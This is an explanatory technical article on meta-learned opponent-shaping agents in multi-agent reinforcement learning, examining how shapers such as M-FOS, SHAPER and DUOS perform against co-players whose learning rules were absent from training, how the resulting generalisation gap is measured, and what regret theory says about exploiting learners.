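# How meta-learned opponent shapers perform against learning rules they were not trained on

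## Background: agents that shape how others learn

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learning agent adapts to what the others are doing. A shaper also takes into account that the others are adapting to it, and chooses its behaviour for its effect on what they learn next. The other agent in the game, called the co-player, uses its experience to update its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The procedure for this update, including the step size, is the co-player's learning rule, and the shaper influences the co-player's future policy through it.

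*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura et al., 2025) sorts the methods into two groups. In one, the designers write the co-player's learning rule into the shaper's own update. In the other, called meta-learning, the shaper learns from experience how its actions change the co-player. It plays many complete learning runs, and an outer optimiser keeps whatever behaviour raised the shaper's total return. Most meta-learned shapers have trained against one kind of co-player, a plain gradient learner. After training, researchers freeze the shaper's parameters and pair it with new co-players. If a new co-player learns by a different rule, the shaper may still steer it, or the same steering behaviour may have no effect. The outcome depends on the game, the co-players used in training, and what the shaper can observe and remember.

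### The games

The standard test is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD). In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In any round, a player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, and 2 more if the other cooperates than if it defects. In a single round, both should defect. Over many rounds, a player can make its cooperation depend on the other's, and many outcomes become stable, including mutual cooperation.

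Many of the experiments restrict players to memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy is defined by five numbers, which are the probabilities of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Given both players' policies, one can calculate their expected returns exactly, with later rounds discounted by a factor γ, usually 0.96. Always defecting is a memory-one policy, and so is tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a less obvious kind, called extortion. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes an extortioner as enforcing a linear relationship between the two players' returns that favours itself, while the co-player still does best by cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's plain-language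 account, *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, says that the extortioner answers defection with defection and usually, but not always, answers cooperation with cooperation.

In Iterated Matching Pennies (IMP), each player shows heads or tails in every round. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who randomises evenly scores zero on average against anyone, so a positive average score means the co-player's choices had a pattern that could be exploited.

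In Chicken, a game of threats, two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, both get 0 if they swerve. If only one swerves, the swerver loses 1 and the other driver gains 1. If they crash, each loses 100. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, give each driver 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, the swerver gets 1 and the other driver gets 4. If the opponent goes straight, a driver who does the same instead of swerving therefore gives up 99 points a round in the older version but only 1 in the newer one. Their IPD payoffs are also non-negative, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and, when one player defects alone, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator, so raw scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

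In Stag Hunt, cooperation depends more on trust than on resisting temptation. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each. If one hunts hare instead, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player can therefore outscore the other only by taking 3 when it could have had 4.

Coin Game moves the prisoner's dilemma onto a small grid, usually three squares by three, where a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both take every coin they can, both average zero. Cooperating means leaving the other's coins alone for many steps in a row, and the players need neural networks because five probabilities are no longer enough to describe a policy. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found the game weak as a test because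 the current positions of players and coins often reveal what the co-player has just done, so a shaper can manage without memory. They turned to a larger grid game, IPD in the Matrix, in which agents with a limited field of view collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then play a round of the dilemma that is scored by the mix each holds.

### The naive learner

The simplest learning rule in this literature belongs to the naive learner. It plays an episode, meaning one complete play of the underlying game, works out which small change to its policy would have raised its own return, and takes a step in that direction:

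φₖ₊₁ = φₖ + α ∇V(φₖ, θₖ)

Here φₖ denotes the naive learner's policy parameters in episode k, θₖ the other agent's policy parameters, V the naive learner's expected return, and α the step size. The naive learner takes the gradient ∇ with respect to φ alone, so it treats θ as fixed, although the other agent may be changing it after every episode.

Two such learners nearly always end up defecting in the IPD. Suppose player B cooperates with probability p after A has cooperated, and with probability q after A has defected. By cooperating, A loses 1 point now and adds 2γ(p − q) to its expected discounted payoff from the next round, since B's cooperation is worth 2 points. So A gains by cooperating only if p − q exceeds 1/(2γ), or about 0.52 when γ is 0.96. In randomly initialised policies, p is as likely to be below q as above it, and a gap that large is uncommon, so both players' gradients usually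 point towards less cooperation. As cooperation falls in every situation, p and q both approach zero, which removes any remaining incentive to cooperate.

B could escape this by keeping p high and q low, which would teach A to cooperate. But B benefits from teaching only when A's policy changes, and B's gradient holds A's policy constant, so the update has no term for that benefit. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners finished at −1.98 per round on average, almost exactly the −2 they would get from permanent mutual defection.

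The label "naive learner" covers more than one algorithm. In matrix games such as the IPD, researchers often give the naive learner the exact gradient, which requires the other agent's current policy, so it is better informed than most real co-players would be. In Coin Game, it has to estimate the gradient from sampled play, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update. Papers also differ in whether they apply the step size α to the summed return or to the per-round average. Lee and colleagues point out that when γ is 0.96, a step size of 1 on the summed return equals a step size of 25 on the per-round average.

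### LOLA and its built-in assumption

Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent accounts for how its own policy affects the co-player's learning. An ordinary learner follows the gradient of its own return, V₁(θ, φ). A LOLA agent instead follows the gradient of V₁(θ, φ + Δφ), its return after the co-player has taken one more learning step. It assumes that this is a naive learning step, Δφ = η ∇V₂(θ, φ), where V₂ is the co-player's return, the gradient is over φ, and η is the co-player's assumed step size. Since Δφ depends on θ, the agent can differentiate through it to find how to change its own policy so that the co-player's next step is more favourable to it. In the IPD, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in most runs, with an average return of −1.06 per round. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning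 Awareness*, note that the agent need not see the co-player's parameters, because it can estimate them from observed moves, but it still assumes the same form of update. That form is often wrong. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call LOLA inconsistent against any co-player that is not a naive learner, including another LOLA agent, and add that η may differ from the co-player's real learning rate. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, so it cannot plan to accept a loss now for a gain twenty episodes later.

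### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues instead treated the co-player's entire learning run as a meta-game, in which each move lasts a whole episode, and trained an agent to play it. They call the method Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS. One learning run is a meta-episode, which other papers call a "trial" or "lifetime".

1. The co-player starts with a fresh random policy. The state of the meta-game is the pair of policies that the two agents currently hold. The shaper may see all of this state or only traces of it, such as the moves in the last episode.
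2. The shaper acts by choosing the policy it will play in the coming episode.
3. The two agents play the episode. The shaper's return from it is the reward for that one move in the meta-game.
4. The co-player applies its learning rule and comes away with a new policy. The shaper has no direct control over this update, but the policy it has just played decided what the co-player had to learn from.
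5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, for 100 episodes in Lu and colleagues' matrix games and 16 in their Coin Game.
6. After the meta-episode, the outer update changes the shaper's own parameters so as to raise J = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, the sum of its returns over all T episodes, with later episodes sometimes discounted. Then a new co-player arrives and the process starts again.

M-FOS is trained to maximise the sum of its rewards across episodes, so it can benefit from giving up reward early to earn more later. In Lu and colleagues' IPD runs, it played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between near-extortion and plain defection, and the naive learner's policy swung back and forth in response. An agent that looks only one step ahead would have had no reason to spend the early episodes making its opponent cooperative.

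The outer update requires only the shaper's score, not information about how the co-player learned. Lu and colleagues tried PPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks. Khan and colleagues used evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the shaper's parameters and then move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. In their long games, only evolutionary training worked.

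### Four ways to build the shaper

The meta-game does not specify what the shaper observes or what form its choice takes. The table below lists four designs that recur in the experiments on unfamiliar learners, starting with M-FOS. The Good Shepherd comes from the 2022 paper of the same name by Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, published at about the same time as Lu and colleagues' paper. SHAPER is a simplification of M-FOS that Khan and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2024. Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) in 2026. The table follows Khan and colleagues in using "history" for memory of events within the current episode and "context" for memory that carries over between episodes.

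| Shaper | What it reads | What it outputs | What it remembers | Co-players in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matrix games | Both players' policies in the last episode | Its complete policy for the next episode | Nothing older than the last episode | One learning rule per shaper: naive learners, LOLA, another meta-learner, or (after a start on naive learners) M-FOS |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | The game itself, and the record of the last episode | A vector that adjusts an inner policy, which picks the moves | History in the inner network, context in the outer one | PPO naive learners, or M-FOS |
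| Good Shepherd, matrix games | Both players' moves in the last round | Its next move, from a policy that never changes | One round | Gradient learners with random starting policies |
| SHAPER | Its own observations, round by round | Its next move | History and context in a single recurrent network | PPO naive learners with random starting policies |
| DUOS, matrix games | Its own record of the last episode, its own policy and its own payoffs | A change to each of the five probabilities in its policy | Context, in a recurrent network and in the policy it keeps adjusting | Copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies, and opponents trained to exploit it |

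M-FOS gets the most information about its co-player in matrix games. It reads the co-player's five probabilities directly, which no ordinary player could do. Lu and colleagues gave this version no memory, reasoning that every co-player they tested updates only from the current pair of policies, so older information could not help. That holds for a naive learner with a fixed step size, but it would fail for a co-player whose next update also depends on earlier episodes, such as one that learns more slowly over time. The Coin Game version has no access to policies. Its outer network processes the last episode and passes a short vector to an inner network, which plays the game and loses its memory after every episode.

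The Good Shepherd calls the shaper a "mechanism" and the learners "participants", terms from the economics of designing institutions. Balaguer and colleagues trained the mechanism over 10,000 outer updates, each of which followed a participant through 50 learning steps. For a matrix game, the trained mechanism is five fixed probabilities, so it cannot react to how far the participant's learning has progressed. It can only play a fixed strategy to which the participant, by pursuing its own return, will adapt in a useful way. Tit-for-tat does this too, but the trained mechanism earned clearly more in the prisoner's dilemma. Balaguer and colleagues built one version that differentiates through the participant's whole learning run, which requires its full learning rule, and another that uses evolution strategies and requires only the returns.

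SHAPER replaces the separate inner and outer agents with one recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every step. This network plays every round of every episode, and its internal state resets only when the meta-episode ends. Khan and colleagues also addressed a detail that earlier work had left implicit. A co-player usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, but each copy of the shaper's internal state has followed only one of them. SHAPER therefore averages its internal states across the batch, so that each copy carries information about all the games the co-player is about to learn from. In their tests, the averaging clearly helped only M-FOS, and only in the IPD. SHAPER's longer memory seems to have made it unnecessary.

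For DUOS, Lee and colleagues trained an update rule, which fills the same role as the naive learner's gradient step. The outer training of the other three produces an agent that plays the game, or a network that gives a policy to one. After each 20-round episode, the DUOS rule takes four inputs for each of the five situations in the memory-one game: how often the situation came up, how often the co-player cooperated there, how likely DUOS was to cooperate, and its average payoff. For each situation, the rule outputs a number between −1 and 1, which DUOS adds to its log-odds of cooperating there. (An even chance has log-odds of 0, and adding 1 raises it to about 73%.) A separate small network then plays the next episode with the new probabilities. Because each change is capped, moving from an even chance to 90% takes at least three episodes.

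DUOS starts each meta-episode with a random policy, so any skill it shows by the end came from the rule. The "experience" the rule reads includes the co-player's visible moves but not its policy, payoffs or learning rule. Training used more information, because Lee and colleagues scored each policy by its exact expected return. They added random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforced the noisy changes that led to higher returns over the rest of the meta-episode, without differentiating through any agent's learning. Coin Game has too many situations to list, so there the rule only adjusts an ordinary policy-gradient step. It groups the moments of play by which coins the players last took and multiplies each group's contribution to the step by a number between −1 and 1, which can shrink or reverse the contribution but not enlarge it.

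Freezing therefore affects these agents differently. A frozen Good Shepherd always uses the same five probabilities. When frozen, M-FOS still picks a new policy every episode, SHAPER still changes its behaviour through its internal state, and DUOS still rewrites its policy after each episode using a fixed rule. These last three can respond to an unfamiliar co-player, but only in ways they learned in training.

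### What "model-free" means

A model-free reinforcement learning algorithm improves an agent by trying actions and recording the outcomes, without a description of how the environment works. For a shaper, the environment includes the co-player's learning, so researchers do not have to write down the co-player's update or take its derivative. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the requirement as black-box access, meaning that one must be able to run the co-player but need not look inside it. This is an advantage over LOLA because researchers can train a shaper against a co-player whose update they cannot differentiate.

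The term describes the training method more than the resulting agent, which has still been trained many times against a particular learning rule. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS for the IPD, they used 1,024 outer updates of 4,096 meta-episodes each, or about 4.2 million complete learning runs, all against naive learners with the same step size. The shaper's weights come to reflect the regularities of those learners, including how fast they change, how they respond to defection, and how long they retain what they learn. LOLA's assumption about the co-player is explicit in its formula, so a researcher who knows that η is wrong can quickly correct it. In a meta-learned shaper, the corresponding assumption is spread across a network, where nobody can read it directly, and correcting it requires retraining.

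The objective also does not reward performance against learning rules absent from training, because the outer update raises only the average of J over the training co-players. Two shapers could therefore score the same in training and perform very differently against a new learner. Suppose one shaper has learned to cooperate for ten episodes and then defect, because the naive learner has always started cooperating by then. Against a co-player with a tenth of the step size, it would defect before the co-player had learned much. A shaper that waited for signs of cooperation would do better, but waiting would not have increased its reward in training if every co-player there started cooperating on schedule.

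Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each type of opponent, and report that it exploits naive learners, LOLA agents and a type of meta-learning agent. Each score therefore comes from a shaper tested against the learning rule it was trained on. The scores are good evidence that the training method can find a way to exploit several kinds of learner, but they don't show how an M-FOS agent trained against naive learners would perform against LOLA.

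## What makes a learning rule unseen, and how transfer is measured

Whether a shaper transfers depends on which learning rules it trained against and on what one compares its score with. A little notation makes both precise. Let f be the co-player's learning rule. It takes the two policies of episode k and returns the co-player's next policy, φₖ₊₁ = f(φₖ, θₖ). The naive learner's gradient step is one example. Let ω stand for the shaper's trained parameters, which determine how it picks θₖ. Its expected return over a whole meta-episode is

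J(ω, f) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T],

where the average covers random starting policies and any chance in play or learning. Meta-training searches for the ω that maximises this return on average over a population ρ of learning rules:

max over ω of E[J(ω, f)], with f drawn from ρ.

In Lu and colleagues' matrix games, ρ contains a single learning rule for each trained shaper. Khan and colleagues write their objective as an average over sampled co-players, but these all learn by PPO and differ only in their starting policies. Lee and colleagues mix several kinds of co-player. In the first stage of DUOS's training, copies of DUOS and naive learners each get 40% of the weight, and the other 20% goes to two players, one that almost always cooperates and one that almost always defects.

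A rule is unseen if it has zero probability under ρ. For a setting that varies along a scale, such as step size, it also matters whether the new value lies inside or outside the training range.

The generalisation gap for a rule f is the return that the best possible shaper would get against it, minus what the frozen shaper gets:

gap(f) = max over ω′ of J(ω′, f) − J(ω, f).

The first term matters because a shaper can gain little against some co-players. Against a player that always defects, no one can average more than −2 per round with the older IPD payoffs, so a frozen shaper that scores −2 has no gap. Researchers estimate the first term by training a specialist, and if the specialist doesn't reach the best possible score, they underestimate the gap.

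Lee and colleagues' checks on SHAPER give a small worked example in the IPD. SHAPER's original IPD experiments used 100 episodes of 100 rounds, while Lee and colleagues' tournament uses 50 episodes of 20. A SHAPER trained in the long format scored 3.63 in that format and 2.67 in the short one, a drop of 0.96. Shapers trained in the short format averaged only 2.97 in it, so the estimated transfer gap is 0.30, less than a third of the drop. The gap may well be larger, since the short-format shapers missed the researchers' target of 3.15.

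### Ways a co-player can differ

Two co-players differ only in learning speed if they pass through the same policies in the same order at different rates. If they move toward different policies, they differ in the direction of learning.

| What differs | Example | Speed or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | A naive learner that starts close to tit-for-tat | Can change both, although the rule is the same |
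| Step size | A naive learner with a tenth of the usual step | Speed only, if steps are small and the shaper's policy is fixed; otherwise both |
| Number of updates | A co-player that stops learning after two episodes | Speed only, if the shaper's policy is fixed |
| Timing of updates | A co-player that sees the shaper's next policy before it updates | Both |
| Optimiser | Adam or momentum in place of plain gradient steps | Both |
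| Network and memory | A recurrent network in place of five probabilities | Both |
| Objective | A different discount, or concern for the other's return | Both, and it can reverse the direction |
| Shaping back | A LOLA agent | Both |

The starting policy can determine where learning ends. In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) describe a game in which each player chooses a single number. The game has two stable outcomes, and both players prefer the same one, but naive learners settle on whichever is nearer to where they began. A test with new random starts can therefore be demanding if the training starts all lay on one side of the boundary between two outcomes.

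Changing the step size comes closest to changing only the learner's speed. If the step size is halved and the number of episodes doubled, a naive learner follows nearly the same path, provided that the steps are small and the shaper's policy is fixed. Most shapers do change their policy, however, and a slower learner will be at a different point on the path when that happens, so its path will differ from then on. Large steps can also make the learner overshoot. Lu and colleagues attribute part of M-FOS's success to the naive learner's failure to reach its best response in a single step, which leaves it always somewhat behind.

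One test changed when the co-player learns. A new M-FOS agent was trained against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps against it before playing. The agent cannot stay ahead of this co-player, and it learned a strategy close to extortion, which works even when the co-player has fully adapted.

Changing the co-player's optimiser changes the path its parameters take as it learns. Suppose the gradient is 10 for one parameter and 1 for another. A plain gradient step moves the first parameter ten times as far. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, moves both equally far on its first step. Optimisers with momentum also use gradients from earlier episodes. As Cooijmans and colleagues note, the current pair of policies then no longer determines the co-player's next update. The matrix-game version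 of M-FOS takes only that pair as input, so it would lack information it needs.

The co-player's network matters for a similar reason. A table holds a separate number for each situation, so a gradient step can change one without changing the others. In a neural network, situations share weights, so learning in one also changes behaviour in the others. An experiment in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* isolates this effect by passing the five numbers of a memory-one policy through a matrix that mixes them. The player can still express every policy it could before. But if the gradient favours less cooperation after a round in which the player cooperated and the other defected, a step that lowers the log-odds of cooperating there by 1 now raises them by 2 in each of the other four situations. LOLA agents with an ordinary table, once tuned, always found tit-for-tat in the iterated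 prisoner's dilemma, but agents with the mixing matrix never did. The same algebra applies to a naive learner, which also follows a gradient.

Changing a co-player's objective can reverse the direction in which it learns. With the older IPD payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a co-player that maximised the sum of both returns would learn to cooperate with anyone. A co-player that stays selfish but has a shorter horizon also behaves differently. At a discount factor of 0.5, the future reward for cooperating with a tit-for-tat player equals the immediate loss, and below 0.5 the co-player can no longer learn to cooperate from playing against tit-for-tat.

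Co-players that are also shapers differ in several of these ways at once. M-FOS, for example, doesn't take gradient steps during play, and its policy can change arbitrarily between episodes. A shaper trained on gradual learners may never have encountered such abrupt changes.

### The same step size in different units

Lee and colleagues gave the naive learner in their matrix-game tournaments a step size of 1. DUOS trained against naive learners with a step size of 3 at first, and later one drawn at random between 1 and 10. The tournament's learner is in fact two and a half times as fast as the fastest learner DUOS trained against, even though its nominal step size is at the bottom of the training range.

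The two step sizes apply to different quantities. Let V be the discounted average return per round, which is (1 − γ) times the discounted sum. The sum is then V/(1 − γ), and a gradient step on it is

α ∇[V/(1 − γ)] = [α/(1 − γ)] ∇V.

With γ = 0.96, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 25, the figure mentioned earlier. The tournament's learner updates on the discounted sum of rewards, while DUOS's training partners updated on the average. A learning rate of 1 in the tournament is therefore equivalent to 25 in DUOS's training, where the highest rate was 10. Cooijmans and colleagues faced the same problem with discounting across episodes, and multiplied their rewards by 1 − γ so that changing the discount would not change the effective learning rate.

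The scale of the payoffs has a similar effect. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the gradient unchanged, but doubling every payoff doubles the gradient, which changes the update as much as doubling the step size would. Copying a step size from a paper with payoffs between −3 and 0 therefore produces a different learner when the payoffs run from 0 to 5.

A naive learner can also be unseen for one entrant but not for another. In the IPD, M-FOS had trained against the step size used in the tournament, which was outside DUOS's training range. In IMP, M-FOS had trained against learners with a step size of 0.1 on the sum, so the tournament's learner was ten times faster than any in its training.

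### Three test designs

In the mildest test, the opponent uses the same learning rule as in training but starts from a new policy. Khan and colleagues evaluated their main results this way, holding the trained shapers fixed and pairing them with freshly initialised naive learners. A good score shows that the shaper did not just memorise particular opponents, but it doesn't show how the shaper would perform against other learning rules.

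Testing transfer between learning rules requires freezing the shaper and giving it a co-player that learns differently. Khan and colleagues did this with a co-player that stops learning partway through, and also by pairing separately trained shapers with each other. Balaguer and colleagues put a frozen mechanism in charge of groups of people. Lee and colleagues' tournaments also test transfer, though they sometimes change more than the learning rule. For example, M-FOS takes its opponent's five probabilities as input, but SHAPER is a recurrent network and does not have them, so Lee and colleagues gave M-FOS a memory-one approximation of SHAPER's policy. If M-FOS does badly in that pairing, either the unfamiliar opponent or the imprecise input could be responsible.

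A third design trains a new shaper for every opponent. Lu and colleagues used this design for their head-to-head tables, so the M-FOS row in each table describes several different networks and does not test generalisation. The tables do provide estimates of the first term in the gap, but such estimates can be rough. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better result. Against LOLA in the IPD, one optimiser gave −1.03 per round and the other −0.73.

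Subtracting a frozen shaper's score from a specialist's gives the gap only if both faced the same co-player, with the same payoffs and number of episodes. When both players are meta-learners, even the specialist's score is hard to define. Cooijmans and colleagues compared their method, MeVa, with M-FOS by testing each against the same three simpler learners. They did not test the two against each other because the two would have had to train together, and it was unclear how to do that fairly.

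### Shaping, exploitation and cooperation

A frozen shaper can succeed or fail at shaping, exploitation or cooperation. Shaping means that the shaper's behavior changes what the co-player learns. Exploitation means that the shaper gains payoff while the co-player ends up with less than in some stated comparison. Cooperation describes what the two players do together.

Shaping, exploitation and cooperation can each occur without the others. In the resource-sharing game of Balaguer and colleagues, the mechanism's goal is the participants' own welfare, so it shapes them without exploiting them. In Khan and colleagues' IPD in the Matrix, two naive learners that trained together earned 5.56 each per episode. An evolved M-FOS agent raised its own return to 15.49 and its co-player's to 23.88, so the shaper earned much less than the player it shaped. A player can exploit a co-player that always cooperates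 by defecting, without shaping it. Two players can also cooperate without shaping if both already tended to cooperate before they met.

Payoffs sometimes show how a shaper exploits a learner. In the IPD, a player that always defects earns at least the payoff for mutual defection, so a co-player that has fully adapted to a fixed policy never earns less than that. If a learner's average stays below that payoff, the shaper must be profiting because the learner is still learning. Cooijmans and colleagues call this dynamical exploitation and contrast it with fixed threats, such as tit-for-tat and extortion, which can also steer a learner. Such threats don't work in IMP because the game is zero-sum, so Cooijmans and colleagues conclude that MeVa's gains there against naive learners and LOLA must be dynamical.

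### The frozen-policy control

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether changes in DUOS's policy affect what a naive learner learns. They recorded 128 ordinary IPD runs, each 50 episodes long, for each of five separately trained copies of DUOS. They then repeated each run with the same naive learner, which started from the same policy as before, but fixed DUOS's policy from the beginning to the one it had used in the final episode. The learner's rule and step size stayed the same, so the only difference was the series of policies it learned from.

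| | Real runs | Final policy fixed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last episode | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last episode | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round, whole run | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, whole run | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The difference in cooperation is 78.8 percentage points (95% interval 75.4 to 82.3), with the same sign for all five copies. By the end of the real runs, DUOS was cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds. A naive learner that faces such behaviour from the start soon learns to defect, so the learner's cooperation in the real runs must have come from DUOS's earlier policies. DUOS's late policy exploited that cooperation.

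The last row shows that the shaper also exploited the naive learner, which earned less in the real runs than in the replays. The learner's 0.90 per round is also below the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

The control rules out only one fixed policy, and a late-stage policy that mostly defects is unlikely to teach anyone to cooperate. Tit-for-tat, fixed from the start, might have done much better. The control would be useless for the Good Shepherd, whose policy never changes, because the replay would be identical to the real run. Yet the Good Shepherd clearly shapes its participants. A large difference between the replay and the real run is therefore good evidence of shaping through change, but finding no difference would not rule out shaping.

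The control also does not establish that DUOS was responding to its co-player. A fixed sequence of policies, friendly at first and hostile later, could produce the same results. One way to check would be to record the 50 policies from one run and replay them against a naive learner with a different starting policy or step size. If the replayed policies worked as well as the live shaper, DUOS would be following a schedule.

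### Why scores and ranks can mislead

A shaper can earn a high score just by being good at the game. Khan and colleagues found that late in meta-training on Coin Game, shapers could collect every coin before an inexperienced co-player reached one. The shaper then scored well by leaving the co-player no rewards to learn from. The researchers changed what the players observe so that inexperienced co-players could still learn, and compared SHAPER with a naive learner that had already mastered the game. This learner averaged 0.70 per episode against inexperienced co-players, while SHAPER averaged 4.63, so skill alone does not explain SHAPER's result.

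In Lee and colleagues' Coin Game experiment, the multipliers that DUOS's rule applies to an ordinary policy-gradient step were all between 0.99 and 1.00 after training, so DUOS had become an ordinary learner with no shaping in its rule. It still beat the PPO naive learner, 0.23 to −0.22 per step, and finished third of five. Someone who looked only at these scores might have credited DUOS with shaping.

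A tournament average also depends on which learners entered, because it is an expectation over the other entrants with equal weight on each. Lee and colleagues scored Chicken twice because they added SHAPER after computing the first results. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the IPD, came first of six without SHAPER and third of seven with it. The naive learner rose from fourth to second even though its score fell from 1.64 to 1.53, because SHAPER did not swerve, which lowered several other entrants' scores by more.

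Rescaling the scores can magnify such shifts. To combine games with different payoffs, the researchers set the worst entrant's score in each game to 0 and the best entrant's to 1. On that scale, the naive learner's score in Chicken rose from 0.20 to 0.87 when SHAPER joined, even though the naive learner's learning rule had not changed.

The mean can also obscure which co-players the points came from. DUOS won the IPD tournament with 2.18 per round despite losing six of its eight pairings, helped by its 3.96 against the naive learner. Without the naive learner in everyone's average, DUOS still comes first, with 1.93. But Reciprocator, a hand-designed method that rewards an agent for returning favours and harms, moves from seventh place to a virtual tie with SHAPER for third. The separate scores against each co-player are therefore more useful than the average for studying transfer.

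An agent can score higher against the same field and still fall in rank. When Lee and colleagues replaced the IPD-trained rule in Chicken with one trained on Chicken, DUOS's score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank fell from first to third. The new rule yielded to opponents that went straight, so DUOS avoided many crashes, but this also raised M-FOS's score from 1.60 to 2.31.

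## How the co-player's learning rule limits what any shaper can gain

The generalisation gap compares a frozen shaper with the best possible one, so its size depends on how much any shaper could earn against the given learner. Game theorists have studied this in a simpler setting, where a learner and an optimiser repeat a one-shot game for T rounds. The learner follows a learning rule, which the optimiser knows and plans against. The optimiser can make some gains against almost any competent learner, but others rely on a weakness of one rule and can turn into losses against another.

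### Regret and the value of committing first

A learner's regret is the difference between what its best single action would have earned, if played in every round, and what it actually earned. If aₜ is the optimiser's action in round t, bₜ the learner's action and u the learner's payoff, then

regret = max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

The regret calculation holds the optimiser's actions fixed. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the optimiser does, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

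Swap regret is stricter. It allows a separate correction for each action, such as replacing every Right with Mid while leaving every Left alone:

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where π assigns a replacement to each action. A learner can have no regret overall and still have high swap regret, if one of its actions was a poor choice in the particular rounds where it played that action.

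A mean-based learner chooses actions based on running totals of what each action would have earned so far. Over T rounds, if one action's total trails another's by more than εT, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most ε, where ε shrinks towards zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights (also called Hedge), a standard example, makes an action exponentially more likely as its total rises.

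The Stackelberg value V is the highest payoff the optimiser can get by committing first to a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each of its actions. The learner sees this strategy and plays a best response, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimiser can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to V against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly best for the learner. The learner then loses a fixed amount each time it plays anything else, so a no-regret learner can do so in only a vanishing share of rounds.

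Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimiser cannot average more than V in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played Left, the optimiser played some average mix of its own actions. Left must have been close to a best response to that mix, because otherwise the learner would have gained by playing another action in those rounds. The same is true of the learner's other actions. Each group of rounds is therefore like one in which the optimiser commits to a mix and the learner best-responds, which never gives the optimiser more than V. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum, or if the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

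### One plan against two learners

With three actions, an optimiser can get more than V against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, where the optimiser's payoff is listed first. They use the square root of the mean-based parameter ε where the table has 0.1.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

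The optimiser gets 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to Bottom exactly half the time, Right is a best response, but the optimiser's gains and losses cancel. Left always gives it 0, so V is 0.

Suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

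| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The optimiser earns nothing for 550 rounds and then 2 in each of the last 450, for a total of 900, or 0.9 per round. This average approaches 1 as the 0.1 shrinks. The learner earns 0 overall, the same as its best single action would have earned, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 more than Right in each of the last 450 rounds. The learner didn't switch to Mid because Mid's total still included the losses from the first half.

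The same schedule does badly against a learner that keeps its swap regret near zero throughout. This learner also plays Left while the optimiser plays Top. After the optimiser switches to Bottom, the learner can stay with Left for about 50 more rounds, but it cannot settle on Right because Mid is better against Bottom. It spends about 450 rounds on Mid instead, and the optimiser ends with about −900. A specialist could have earned roughly 0 from this learner by playing Bottom just under half the time, so the schedule's generalisation gap is about 0.9 per round. Committing to that fixed mix would also have earned roughly 0 from the mean-based learner, given enough rounds.

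Only low swap regret protects a learner in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that for any learner without it, there is some game in which an optimiser can beat V by a fixed amount per round.

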